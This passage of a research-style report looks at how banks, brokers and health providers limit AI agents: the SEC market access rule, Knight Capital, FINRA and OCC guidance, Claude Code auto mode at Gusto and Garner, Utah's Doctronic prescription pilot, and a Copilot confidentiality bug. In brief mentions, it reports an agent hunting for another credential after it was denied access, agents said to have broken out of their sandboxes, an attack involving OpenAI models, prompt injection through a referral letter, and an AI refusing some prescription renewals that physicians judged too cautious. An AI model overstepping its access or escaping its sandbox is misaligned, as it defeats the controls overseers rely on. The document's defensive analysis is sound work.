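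Clinton wants a person to review any destructive or irreversible decision by an agent that reads untrusted material. That can work if the firm defines such decisions narrowly enough that few need review.

### The cost of strict limits

Clinton argues that if a firm bans agents to avoid these problems, employees will connect their own without telling it, leaving the firm with "zero telemetry and generally no off switch". In Clinton's experience, people get around security mainly because the approved route is slow. Clinton gives no figures for how often this happens and works for a company that sells agents. Still, the explanation is plausible, and a security team that bans agents may never learn that staff are using them anyway.

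When staff obey a ban on coding agents, a bank also loses the help those agents could give. Clinton reports that by July 2026, an internal agent wrote more than half of the code that Anthropic's staff and agents submitted for review. The agent works in temporary virtual machines without access to production keys, and a person reviews the code before Anthropic accepts it. A bank shouldn't expect the same share, because an AI developer is an unusual employer.

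Clinton instead suggests asking four questions about each proposed use: what untrusted content the agent reads, what it can do and on whose behalf, how large the blast radius is, and what the firm can observe. The incident agent passed easily. Anthropic judged that it read no untrusted content, because its material was the company's own logs and chat messages. That judgment may be too generous, since logs often record text that outsiders send, such as the address in a web request. The answer about what the agent could do became outdated when the model improved, so firms that use these questions should ask them again after each upgrade.

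The argument against strictness is strongest for bans and slow approvals, and weaker for enforced limits, some of which make an agent more convenient to use. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, greatly reduces permission prompts. An administrator can also remove an agent's ability to delete records without affecting its searches. Most employees would then have little reason to look for another tool, unless their job involved deleting records.

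Where a firm sets a limit also matters, because managed settings for Claude Code don't bind a different agent that an employee installs without approval. A cap in the payment system still applies to that agent, but the employee's login may give it access to thousands of customer files, and it can send all of them to a company the firm has never heard of. To prevent that, the firm would have to restrict how many files one login can open, or where its computers can send data.

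## Banks and brokers: what the rules require and what firms have built

US brokers had to put an enforced limit between their trading software and the market long before AI agents existed. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted the market access rule. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or to an alternative trading system, a private venue that matches buyers with sellers. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it covers a broker's orders whether they come from a person, a conventional program or an agent.

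### How a broker checks an order

The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires a broker to have controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if the order would put the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders with an implausible price or size, apparent duplicates, and orders for securities the customer may not trade. Only people and accounts the broker has approved may use the trading systems, and surveillance staff must receive a report immediately after each trade.

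The rule leaves the numbers to the broker. Suppose a broker limits a customer to 10 million dollars of orders a day and 500,000 dollars for any one order, and rejects prices more than 5 per cent away from the last trade. The customer has already used 9.8 million dollars of the daily limit, and the share last traded at 50 dollars. Four orders arrive in turn:

| Order | Value | Decision |
|---|---|---|
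| Buy 2,000 shares at 50 dollars | 100,000 dollars | Send, which brings the day's total to 9.9 million |
| Buy 2,000 shares at 60 dollars | 120,000 dollars | Reject, because the price is 20 per cent above the last trade |
| Buy 20,000 shares at 50 dollars | 1 million dollars | Reject, because the order is too large |
| Buy 4,000 shares at 50 dollars | 200,000 dollars | Reject, because the day's total would reach 10.1 million |

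The last order is fine by itself, so the broker can catch it only by keeping a running total, just as the insurer in the earlier example needed a daily limit to stop its agent from splitting one large refund into eight small ones.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, publishes its inspection findings and examples of good practice. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* covers both hard blocks, which stop an order, and soft blocks, which hold it until an employee decides whether to release it. A soft block is much like a permission prompt, and a busy employee could release orders without reading them. FINRA's examples of good practice include written steps for the employee to follow, a recorded reason for each release, and a separate supervisory review of those reasons, which together can show a broker which employees release every order.

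### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large US broker, handled customers' orders automatically using a router, a program that sends orders to trading venues. In 2005 Knight moved a section of the router's code, which broke one of its functions. Nobody was supposed to use that function any more, but Knight left it in place. In late July 2012 the firm installed new code incorrectly, and when the market opened on 1 August, some customer orders triggered the broken function. It couldn't detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders.

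Knight's router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to the SEC (2013). That is about 1,500 orders a second and 19,000 for each customer order. Knight traded more than 397 million shares, acquired several billion dollars in unwanted positions, and lost over $460 million.

Limits on the price and size of each order might not have helped much. Knight traded only about 100 shares for every order the router sent, which suggests that most orders looked ordinary. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control just before orders left for the market, such as one comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight's financial controls also couldn't reject orders that took the whole firm over its capital limit. Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, explains that Knight had a risk-monitoring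 tool but hadn't linked it to order entry. The router therefore kept trading while technology staff looked for the fault.

Staff had a chance to prevent the losses. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them that day.

The SEC also criticised how Knight reviewed its controls. The firm had mostly listed them and checked that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market abuse unit, said that firms must ask the same question about every component and identify what would limit the harm, which is essentially a question about blast radius. The rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify each year that its controls comply. The SEC's order, as quoted by Mondaq, rejected a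 certificate that confirmed only that processes existed.

Knight paid a penalty of 12 million dollars, without admitting or denying the findings. It was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule.

A payment system can make the kind of comparison Knight lacked by checking each of an agent's payments against the invoices staff have approved. A firm should also remove tools its agent no longer needs, because Knight's losses began with a function nobody meant to use.

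### The market access rule and the four tests

A market access check runs in the broker's order systems, outside any model that writes the orders. The rule places the check under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so customers and suppliers can't change it. But the wording doesn't clearly exclude the broker's own agent. If an agent working for the risk department could edit the limits, the broker might still formally have exclusive control, but the limits would no longer constrain the agent. A broker therefore has to deny its trading agents' credentials access to the risk settings, even though the rule doesn't explicitly require this.

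The broker's employees are the people most likely to loosen a limit, and they sometimes raise a customer's credit during the day. FINRA has found firms that did so without approval or a recorded reason, or that had no procedure for reversing a temporary increase. It has also faulted brokers for letting a trading venue set their limits unilaterally. Brokers may use outside risk software, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, but they must keep exclusive control of it and cannot rely solely on the vendor's assurances when checking it. A broker would struggle to meet that standard if it left a limit at the vendor's default and the vendor could change it in an update. The rule has one exception, which lets a broker hand certain regulatory checks, but not the financial limits, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and has better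 information about the person behind the order.

Some brokers have also left gaps in their checks. FINRA found that some firms excluded certain types of order from their price controls, and that others ran separate risk systems without considering a customer's activity across all of them. The rule covers only trading, so even checking every order wouldn't stop an agent from emailing a client's portfolio to a stranger.

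The law requires a broker to fix problems with its controls promptly, including any bypass, and to review the controls at least once a year. These duties take the place of a software maker's promise to repair a bypass. A serious failure can lead to a penalty, as it did for Knight.

A properly built check under this rule is a security boundary for orders. The rule can't ensure that the boundary is tight enough, because it requires only that controls be "reasonably designed" to limit the risk. FINRA has found firms whose limits were unreasonable for their business.

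### What FINRA suggests for agents

FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in its annual oversight report of 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The report's chapter *GenAI* warned that agents might exceed the user's intended authority, disclose sensitive data, or take so many steps that nobody could trace a result. It suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to involve a person, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions, but it didn't recommend any particular restriction.

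In January 2026, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, Ruppert, described the kinds of agent that brokers were beginning to explore in a post titled *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. They included agents that devise trading strategies and execute trades, with varying amounts of human oversight. He added that the post created no new requirements.

FINRA's guidance had become much more specific by the end of the year. Almazora (2026) reported in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that the 2027 edition of FINRA's report, published on 7 December, suggests giving agents narrow access to systems and no access to those that trade, make payments or modify accounts. FINRA also suggests keeping detailed activity logs and giving someone clear authority to shut an agent down. A quarter of its member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year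 earlier.

A broker can follow FINRA's suggestion by keeping payment credentials out of the agent's reach, which is a boundary, or by only adding a line to the agent's instructions, which is a default. The suggestion would also rule out the trade execution agents in Ruppert's list. Brokers can still run those agents, since these are suggestions, but the market access rule applies to the orders they place.

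FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. Rule 3110, for example, requires a supervisory system suited to the firm's business. The section on agents is voluntary, but a broker is still responsible if its agent sends a customer a misleading message.

### What US banking agencies require

In April 2026 the three main federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from a faulty calculation such as a credit score. The agencies are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that generative and agentic AI are "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore outside the new guidance.

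The guidance also excludes software that applies fixed rules that have no basis in statistical or economic theory. It therefore does not cover an agent that requests payments or, in most cases, the policy engine that refuses them. A bank might still apply the guidance to a conventional fraud model that advises the agent.

Even for the models it does cover, the guidance sets no enforceable standards. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that supervisors won't criticise a bank for departing from it unless poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a violation of law. Banks still need controls for agents, even though the guidance excludes them. Roval AI's blog post *SR 26-2 lands* quotes the sentence after the exclusion, which tells banks to let their own risk management determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out.

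The agencies also did not discourage banks from using agents. In a spring report quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC said that banks might consider using agentic AI more widely for "material financial decisions", but warned that such systems are hard to explain and validate. In April the agencies planned to ask banks formally for information about their use of AI. The Daily Record (2026) noted in June that such a request imposes no rules and that regulators were not yet being prescriptive.

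The OCC (2026) has since gone further, publishing a framework for examiners who assess banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the US administration's term for AI in general. It covers agents, and its examples of use include credit decisions, payments and customer service. The framework has sections on permitted uses, testing, suppliers, audit records and controls for human oversight. A person "in the loop" usually has to approve an action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" watches the system and can intervene. The framework also sorts agents into tiers by risk, but it calls both the tiers and the controls illustrative. A bank should expect an examiner to ask what its agents may do, but the framework doesn't require it to block particular actions, whereas the market access rule requires a broker to reject particular orders.

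State agencies have taken a similar approach. They supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). These will matter most to small banks, since the federal guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

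Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported in September that state attorneys general had asked Congress for firmer rules, whereas federal agencies had spent the year leaving AI agents out of their guidance. In October the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The senator worried that examiners might see a risk from AI and be unable to press a bank to deal with it.

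### The questions supervisors asked in October

*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026), citing six unnamed people, reported that US regulators were asking banks whether they use agents for cyber defence and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. *监管加紧围堵AI自主代理风险 银行金融稳定承压* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese account of the same scrutiny, adds that examiners asked whether a bank sets clear limits on its AI systems, how it monitors and approves their actions, whether it can audit their decisions, and whether it can shut them down quickly.

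A bank could answer all of these with a policy document, or with much stronger evidence if it gives each agent a login with narrow permissions and shows the examiner a refused request. Knight had written procedures too, but a control that could reject orders would have been far more useful.

European supervisors were more concerned with recovery. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank pressed banks to improve their plans for restoring systems after an attack, fearing that advances in AI could disrupt markets sooner than they had expected. CFi.CN reports that supervisors want backups completely independent of a bank's main systems. Such a backup also helps against the bank's own agents if none of them has a credential for it, because an agent that deleted the live database could not delete the copy.

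Pape (2026, *ECB tells banks*) reported in July that the ECB had ordered banks to fix weaknesses in their defences against AI-related cyber threats by 31 October. The order covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley.

### DORA and Singapore's guidelines

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. It has no rules specific to AI agents, but several of its general requirements affect them, including one that firms limit access to systems and data to what approved work requires. A bank would struggle to justify leaving a token that could delete everything where an agent could find it, as happened at PocketOS, a software company that was not a financial firm under DORA.

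DORA also requires firms to test and approve changes to their systems, and they remain responsible even when a supplier does the work. A European bank should probably review an update that replaces permission prompts with a classifier. The law sets no maximum payment and doesn't specify when a person must approve an agent's action.

In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that explicitly cover AI agents. Under the proposal, a firm's directors and senior managers would oversee its use of AI. The firm would keep an inventory of its AI systems, rate the risk of each, and apply controls such as human oversight, testing and monitoring in proportion to that risk. Guidelines in Singapore are not law, but the authority considers how well a firm follows them when assessing the firm.

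| Rule or document | Legal force | Enforced limit on agents | Human oversight of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Binding | Required for orders | Reports to staff after each trade |
| FINRA's 2026 report | Suggestions | A matter to consider | A matter to consider |
| FINRA's 2027 report | Suggestions | No access to trading, payments or account changes | Authority to shut the agent down |
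| US model risk guidance, April 2026 | Not enforceable | None, since it excludes agents | None, since it excludes agents |
| OCC's framework for examiners | Guides inspections | Examiners consider permitted uses | Examiners consider human controls |
| DORA | Binding | Required for access to systems and data | Nothing specific to agents |
| Singapore's guidelines, as proposed | Not binding, but affects supervision | No fixed limit | Expected in proportion to risk |

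The two binding entries are general rules that apply to agents without mentioning them. Everything written specifically about agents is a suggestion, a proposal or a guide for inspectors. A firm that wants to know what it must enforce should therefore start with the older rules for the activity itself, such as trading or access to customer data, then use the newer documents to find risks those rules don't cover.

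### What firms have built

Gusto, which provides payroll software to small businesses, has described its controls on coding agents in unusual detail. The account is a customer story from Anthropic, whose product Gusto was using, so it is not independent. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Gusto's engineers adopted Claude Code's auto mode because repeated permission prompts were slowing them down. Martin Emde, who works on the company's AI developer tools, had started 2,425 sessions since December, mostly in auto mode.

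Emde's team found that the classifier had blocked at least one action in roughly 10 per cent of sessions since mid-May. Vorwerck treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. The figure shows that the classifier intervenes, but some of the blocked actions may have been safe, and the figure doesn't include any dangerous actions the classifier missed.

Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, turns auto mode off for the most sensitive work. When an agent is changing production infrastructure or sending requests to live systems, Kunsman uses a mode that still allows file edits, and reviews each tool call by hand. This fits the evidence that people should save their attention for a few important decisions. But both modes are safety defaults, and as Vorwerck describes it, the engineer decides when to switch. The protection therefore depends on Kunsman remembering to switch and on colleagues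 having the same habit.

Gusto also has a control outside Claude Code, a proxy that restricts which tools an agent can use and inspects prompts. The proxy handles traffic between Gusto's agents and the many outside tools they reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. The tool restrictions can be a boundary if neither the agent nor the engineer can change them, but prompt inspection is likely to miss some attacks.

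However, the proxy covers only MCP traffic. Kunsman's production work includes direct requests to live systems, which may not pass through it. If they don't, the boundary for that work has to come from the permissions of the agent's login. Gusto may well have limited those permissions too, but the published account doesn't describe how.

Large financial companies have published less about their limits. IBM Promontory's *Beyond the Black Box*, a consultancy paper, collects several companies' own statements:

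- Mastercard announced Agent Pay in 2025, a service that lets AI agents pay on a customer's behalf, with consumer controls and authorisation safeguards.
- Nasdaq Verafin, which makes software against financial crime, announced "digital workers" that screen for sanctions and review high-risk customers with minimal supervision.
- State Street, a bank that serves large investors, said in its 2025 annual report that it was introducing agents for multistep processes and expected them to reinforce its risk controls.

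Mastercard's design is the most likely to be a security boundary, because a payment network can refuse a transaction no matter what the customer's agent requests. It is unclear from IBM Promontory's summary of the announcement whether the network enforces a customer's spending limit or relies on the agent to follow it.

A limit of that kind also affects who bears a loss. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining banks' policies on liability for AI agents, including whether those policies are unfair. A bank that could enforce a customer's limit itself, but relies on the agent to follow it, would have a weak case for making the customer pay for the loss.

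Nasdaq Verafin's agents present a harder problem, because a sanctions decision has no amount to cap. The permission an agent needs to clear innocent customers also lets it wrongly clear a sanctioned one. A bank could block the agent from clearing an exact match with a name on the sanctions list, and have staff recheck a random sample of the rest. The block would be a boundary. The rechecks would catch only some mistakes, but they would let the bank estimate how many the agent makes.

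State Street's statement names no particular control, so an outsider can't classify its approach as either a default or a boundary.

IBM Promontory advises banks to classify uses of AI as permitted, restricted or prohibited, to give each agent only the tools it needs, and to require human oversight above thresholds such as a transaction's value. It also recommends testing whether an agent accepts being denied access to a system. The PocketOS agent would have failed that test because it went looking for another credential.

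### How banks reacted to the evaluation incidents

*Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks* (Crosman, August 2026) presented Anthropic's evaluation incidents as a warning to banks to stay vigilant as they adopt AI. The test environments had internet access by mistake, but American Banker, which published the article, described the agents as having broken out of their sandboxes. A bank that relied on the headline might pay for a stronger sandbox before checking the one it has.

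The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which involved a breakout, was among the incidents that caused wider alarm in the industry. Anand and colleagues reported in October that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, was urging company leaders to join an industry group on AI risks. An executive at a large European bank feared major damage to banks and markets within six months. These reactions show concern, but not that any bank has changed what its own agents may do.

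Anand and colleagues also described an attack on South Korean banks. The security company CrowdStrike concluded that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent together with Claude Code. As with customers' agents, the banks could constrain the attacker's agent only through limits in their own systems.

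## Health care: what the rules require and what organisations have built

The main data security law for US hospitals is the HIPAA Security Rule, which covers electronic health information that can identify a patient. It has no provisions specific to AI agents, but it divides many of its detailed instructions into "required" and "addressable" ones, a split that resembles the one between fixed and adjustable controls. US hospitals have no counterpart to the market access rule, which requires brokers to reject particular orders.

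### Required and addressable safeguards

An organisation must carry out every required specification in the HIPAA Security Rule. Addressable specifications exist to give organisations more flexibility, according to the US health department's *What is the difference between addressable and required implementation specifications?* Open Exam Prep's study guide, *HIPAA Security Rule*, lists the three choices for an addressable specification: adopt it, document an equivalent alternative, or document why the specification isn't reasonable.

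"Addressable" therefore doesn't mean optional. Encryption is addressable, but a hospital that leaves it out needs written reasons to show an investigator. By contrast, people who can change a safety default usually don't have to give a reason.

Whether a measure is legally required or addressable also doesn't determine how well it prevents unauthorised access. Once a hospital encrypts its laptops, a thief without the key can't read the files, even though encryption is only addressable. The law requires a risk analysis, but that is a document and can't block access itself.

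In January 2025 HHS proposed to end the split and make nearly all of the instructions mandatory. The *HIPAA Security Proposed Rule Cheat Sheet* reports that HHS's advisory committee had found many organisations treating "addressable" as optional, when they should have adopted a reasonable alternative. It also reports that a court had accepted, and HHS disagreed, that an organisation could meet the encryption requirement by asking employees to sign an agreement to encrypt portable devices. Such an agreement has the same weakness as a rule in an agent's instructions, because it protects the data only if the employee follows it.

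Under the proposal, a hospital could no longer skip encryption by explaining why. The current split between "required" and "addressable" safeguards still appears to be in force in December 2026. Linford & Co's *HIPAA Security Rule Requirements* reports that HHS missed its target date after objections to the cost and timetable, and that the proposal is not legally binding. Organisations would have 180 days to comply once HHS issued a final rule.

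### An agent that reads patient records

The rule's technical safeguards include access control and audit controls, as Open Exam Prep's *The HIPAA Security Rule* explains. The access standard applies to software programs as well as people, and each user needs a unique identifier. The audit standard requires an organisation to record and examine activity in systems that hold patient data.

Suppose a clinic has an agent prepare notes each night for the next day's 40 appointments. If the agent works under a nurse's login, it can open every record the nurse can. When it reads files at two in the morning, the log will show the nurse reading them, and an investigator may be unable to tell whether it was the nurse or the agent.

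If the agent has its own login, the clinic can identify its actions in the log. The clinic can also set the record system to block access to the records of any patient who isn't on the next day's list. Then a hidden instruction in a referral letter can't make the agent open any other record, though the agent could still copy one patient's details into another's notes. The Security Rule doesn't limit how many records an agent can open, so the clinic has to set the limit.

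Automatic logoff, which ends a session after a period of inactivity, is addressable. It does little to restrain an agent that is never idle. The clinic could instead issue a credential that expires at 6 a.m. and document why this is an equivalent measure.

Examining the log takes more work than keeping it. This one agent would open about 10,000 records in 250 working days, too many to review by hand. A short program could compare each opened record with the appointment list. A mismatch would show that the clinic's access limit had failed.

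Encryption helps less when an agent discloses data than when a laptop is stolen. Open Exam Prep notes that a breach of properly encrypted data is presumed not to require notification. But an agent reads records after the system has decrypted them, so if it emails a diagnosis to a stranger, the stranger can read it.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant, has been testing a system in Utah since January 2026 that renews prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explained that state and federal law don't technically allow AI to do this, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. The pilot's specific limits therefore come mostly from a contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial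 Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 even though its title includes the word "draft".

A patient proves their identity through an outside verification company and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. Doctronic's system reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a clinician. Otherwise the AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health, then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

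#### Which drugs it can renew

The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if the drug is on a list of 192 and a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The agreement excludes controlled substances. Doctronic also left out injectable drugs for safety, its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*).

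The pilot's signed drug list includes ibuprofen, celecoxib and other common painkillers, although Fortune (2026) reported that the pilot excludes drugs for pain management. The list also includes antidepressants and blood thinners such as apixaban, for which a mistaken renewal could do serious harm. Utah has since removed one drug, according to *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the medical licensing board.

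#### What physicians review

| Phase | Patients | Physician review under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, afterwards |

Press accounts describe weaker review than the contract requires. Fortune reported that physicians would check the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine and 10 per cent after that, and Fierce Healthcare reported that the 10 per cent sampling would happen in phase two. Both the contract and the state's letter to the licensing board, Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), state that phase two requires review soon after each prescription.

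Phase one works like a permission prompt, except that the person answering is qualified in the field. Fierce Healthcare reported that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases. The reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations and asked for more information on the other 9 per cent. Claude Code users refuse only 3 per cent of prompts. The physicians withheld approval more often than that, so they were probably reading what they approved. However, nobody planted an unsafe renewal to test whether they would catch it.

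A second physician reviewed the disputed cases. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The AI declined to renew in the remaining 28 per cent of requests, and physicians considered 31 per cent of those decisions too cautious. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has started an independent review.

If 3 per cent of the AI's approvals would satisfy neither physician, 1,000 approvals would include about 30 such cases. On average, a phase three sample would find at most two or three of them, possibly after the patients had collected the medicine. The state can use sampling to estimate how often the AI goes wrong, but not to hold back a particular prescription.

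The agreement also sets no pass mark for moving to the next phase, though it names measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI. In a later agreement with another company, Legion Health, the Utah Department of Commerce requires physician agreement above 98 per cent in the first phase and above 99 per cent in the second. Doctronic's figures of 91 and 97 per cent would both fall short of these thresholds, if the two agreements measure the same thing.

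#### Which limits lie outside the model

| Limit | What applies it | Outside the AI model? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | An outside verification company | Yes |
| Current drug and dose | Surescripts' records, which Doctronic's system consults | The records are, but the agreement doesn't specify what compares them |
| No controlled substances | "Hard stops", according to the state | Probably |
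| List of 192 drugs | The contract, which doesn't specify a mechanism | Unclear |
| Referral of complex cases | Doctronic's AI system | Mostly not |
| Automatic review of conversations | A language model acting as judge | No, though it may be a separate model |
| Approval in phase one | A physician | Yes |
| Query before dispensing | The pharmacist, who is told that an AI issued the renewal | Yes |

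The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about April, reports that outside testers found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse in Doctronic's AI system. The Office concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. That is a reasonable standard for a safety default, but a security boundary also has to withstand deliberate misuse.

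In phase one, a physician still has to approve any renewal that a manipulated AI recommends. By phase three, most renewals will reach the pharmacy without a physician's approval, so the drug list and the Surescripts comparison will matter much more. A few lines of ordinary code could check that the drug is on the list and the dose matches the record, and nothing said to the AI would change the result.

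Other decisions have no such record to check against. For example, the AI relies on the patient to report new symptoms. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. The state's slides later listed improved requirements for records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot.

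#### Who can loosen the limits

The Office's director can amend Doctronic's safety plan in writing after consulting the licensing division. Either party can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. Doctronic can't add drugs to the list alone, but it appears to have more freedom over how cautious the AI is. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, after physicians found some refusals too strict. The safety plan provides for regular updates to "safety parameters". A firm that tunes its AI to refuse less often should repeat the physician review, because the earlier results came from a more cautious system.

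The medical licensing board can only advise. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a sound reason in phase one, but it won't apply once the pilot reaches phase three. The Office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

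By about April, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the Office, and the pilot was still in phase one around August. In October, Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported that the state was adding pilots in areas such as acne care and postpartum physical therapy. On 9 October, Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, covered Doctronic as one of four pilots and noted that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined the programme. Doctronic's 12-month agreement ran until late October. It allows one extension of up to a year, which the pilot would need to run legally in December.

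### Garner Health's default for 550 employees

In February 2026, Garner Health, a health care technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees, including those outside engineering. Vorwerck reports that the company connected Claude Code to its core systems, among them Salesforce for customer records, Zendesk for support requests and Snowflake for stored data. Garner then used managed settings to make auto mode everyone's default.

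Previously, staff maintained lists of approved commands by hand, and Claude Code often rejected commands that combined several steps. With auto mode, customer support employees don't have to judge shell commands, and everyone starts with the same check.

Employees can still leave auto mode unless administrators block the other modes, and Vorwerck doesn't mention whether Garner disabled bypass mode. Teams working on the company's core intellectual property have also adjusted the classifier's instructions to make it more or less permissive. Even if everyone stays in auto mode, the classifier will miss some dangerous actions.

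The setting also doesn't change what Claude can reach, even if Garner switches to Manual mode. If an employee's Snowflake login can read every patient's claims, the agent can probably read them too, and the classifier has to recognise a harmful query among many ordinary ones. A narrower login would remove the need for that judgement.

Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner, added a rule that auto mode should not approve messages to other people, such as emails and Slack posts. This means a person reviews an action that is hard to reverse, but only if the classifier recognises it as a message. An ask rule on the email tool wouldn't depend on the classifier.

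Magnussen said much of the company's confidence comes from its telemetry, which records what the agents do. Without it, he said, letting everyone build their own workflows would be "very dangerous". The records would also help with HIPAA's audit requirement if they show which patient's data an agent opened.

### The Copilot confidentiality fault

A rule enforced by code can fail if the code has a bug. Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that can search a user's email, is supposed to exclude messages marked confidential when the employer's data loss prevention policy requires it. In January 2026 customers found it was summarising some of those messages anyway.

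Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) traces the fault to what Microsoft called a "code issue", which let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, and Microsoft's notice is dated 3 February. Inboxes were unaffected, but DIGIT reported that threads in those two folders could include incoming emails. In a hospital, Copilot might therefore expose a patient's original message along with the doctor's reply.

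The policy met the first of the four tests because it was a fixed rule outside the model, but the rule didn't work in two folders, so nobody had to trick the model. Faults like this are why Anderson wanted security mechanisms small enough to test completely. An employer could have found this one by putting a harmless labelled email in each folder and asking Copilot about it, and could repeat the test after every update.

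A second control limited the damage, because Copilot was searching each user's own mailbox and the permissions on other people's mailboxes still worked. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, Microsoft said that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see, and that the company had sent a fix to business customers worldwide. The main remaining danger was that a user might paste a summary into a document without realising that it came from a confidential email.

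There is little evidence of any effect on health organisations. *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, a page on the news aggregator Briefly, reports that a support portal for the UK's National Health Service (NHS) reposted Microsoft's notice. The repost suggests that the NHS thought its staff might be affected, but not that patient information reached the wrong person.

NHS England acknowledges in its guidance that Copilot agents may be able to interact with other local systems, but says they should not access patient record or triage systems. As written, this is an instruction to staff, but a hospital can turn it into a boundary by giving no Copilot agent a login for the record system. NHS England also tells organisations to restrict personal data in Microsoft 365 to people who need it. Those permissions would still protect a patient's letter if Copilot ignored the letter's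 confidentiality label again.
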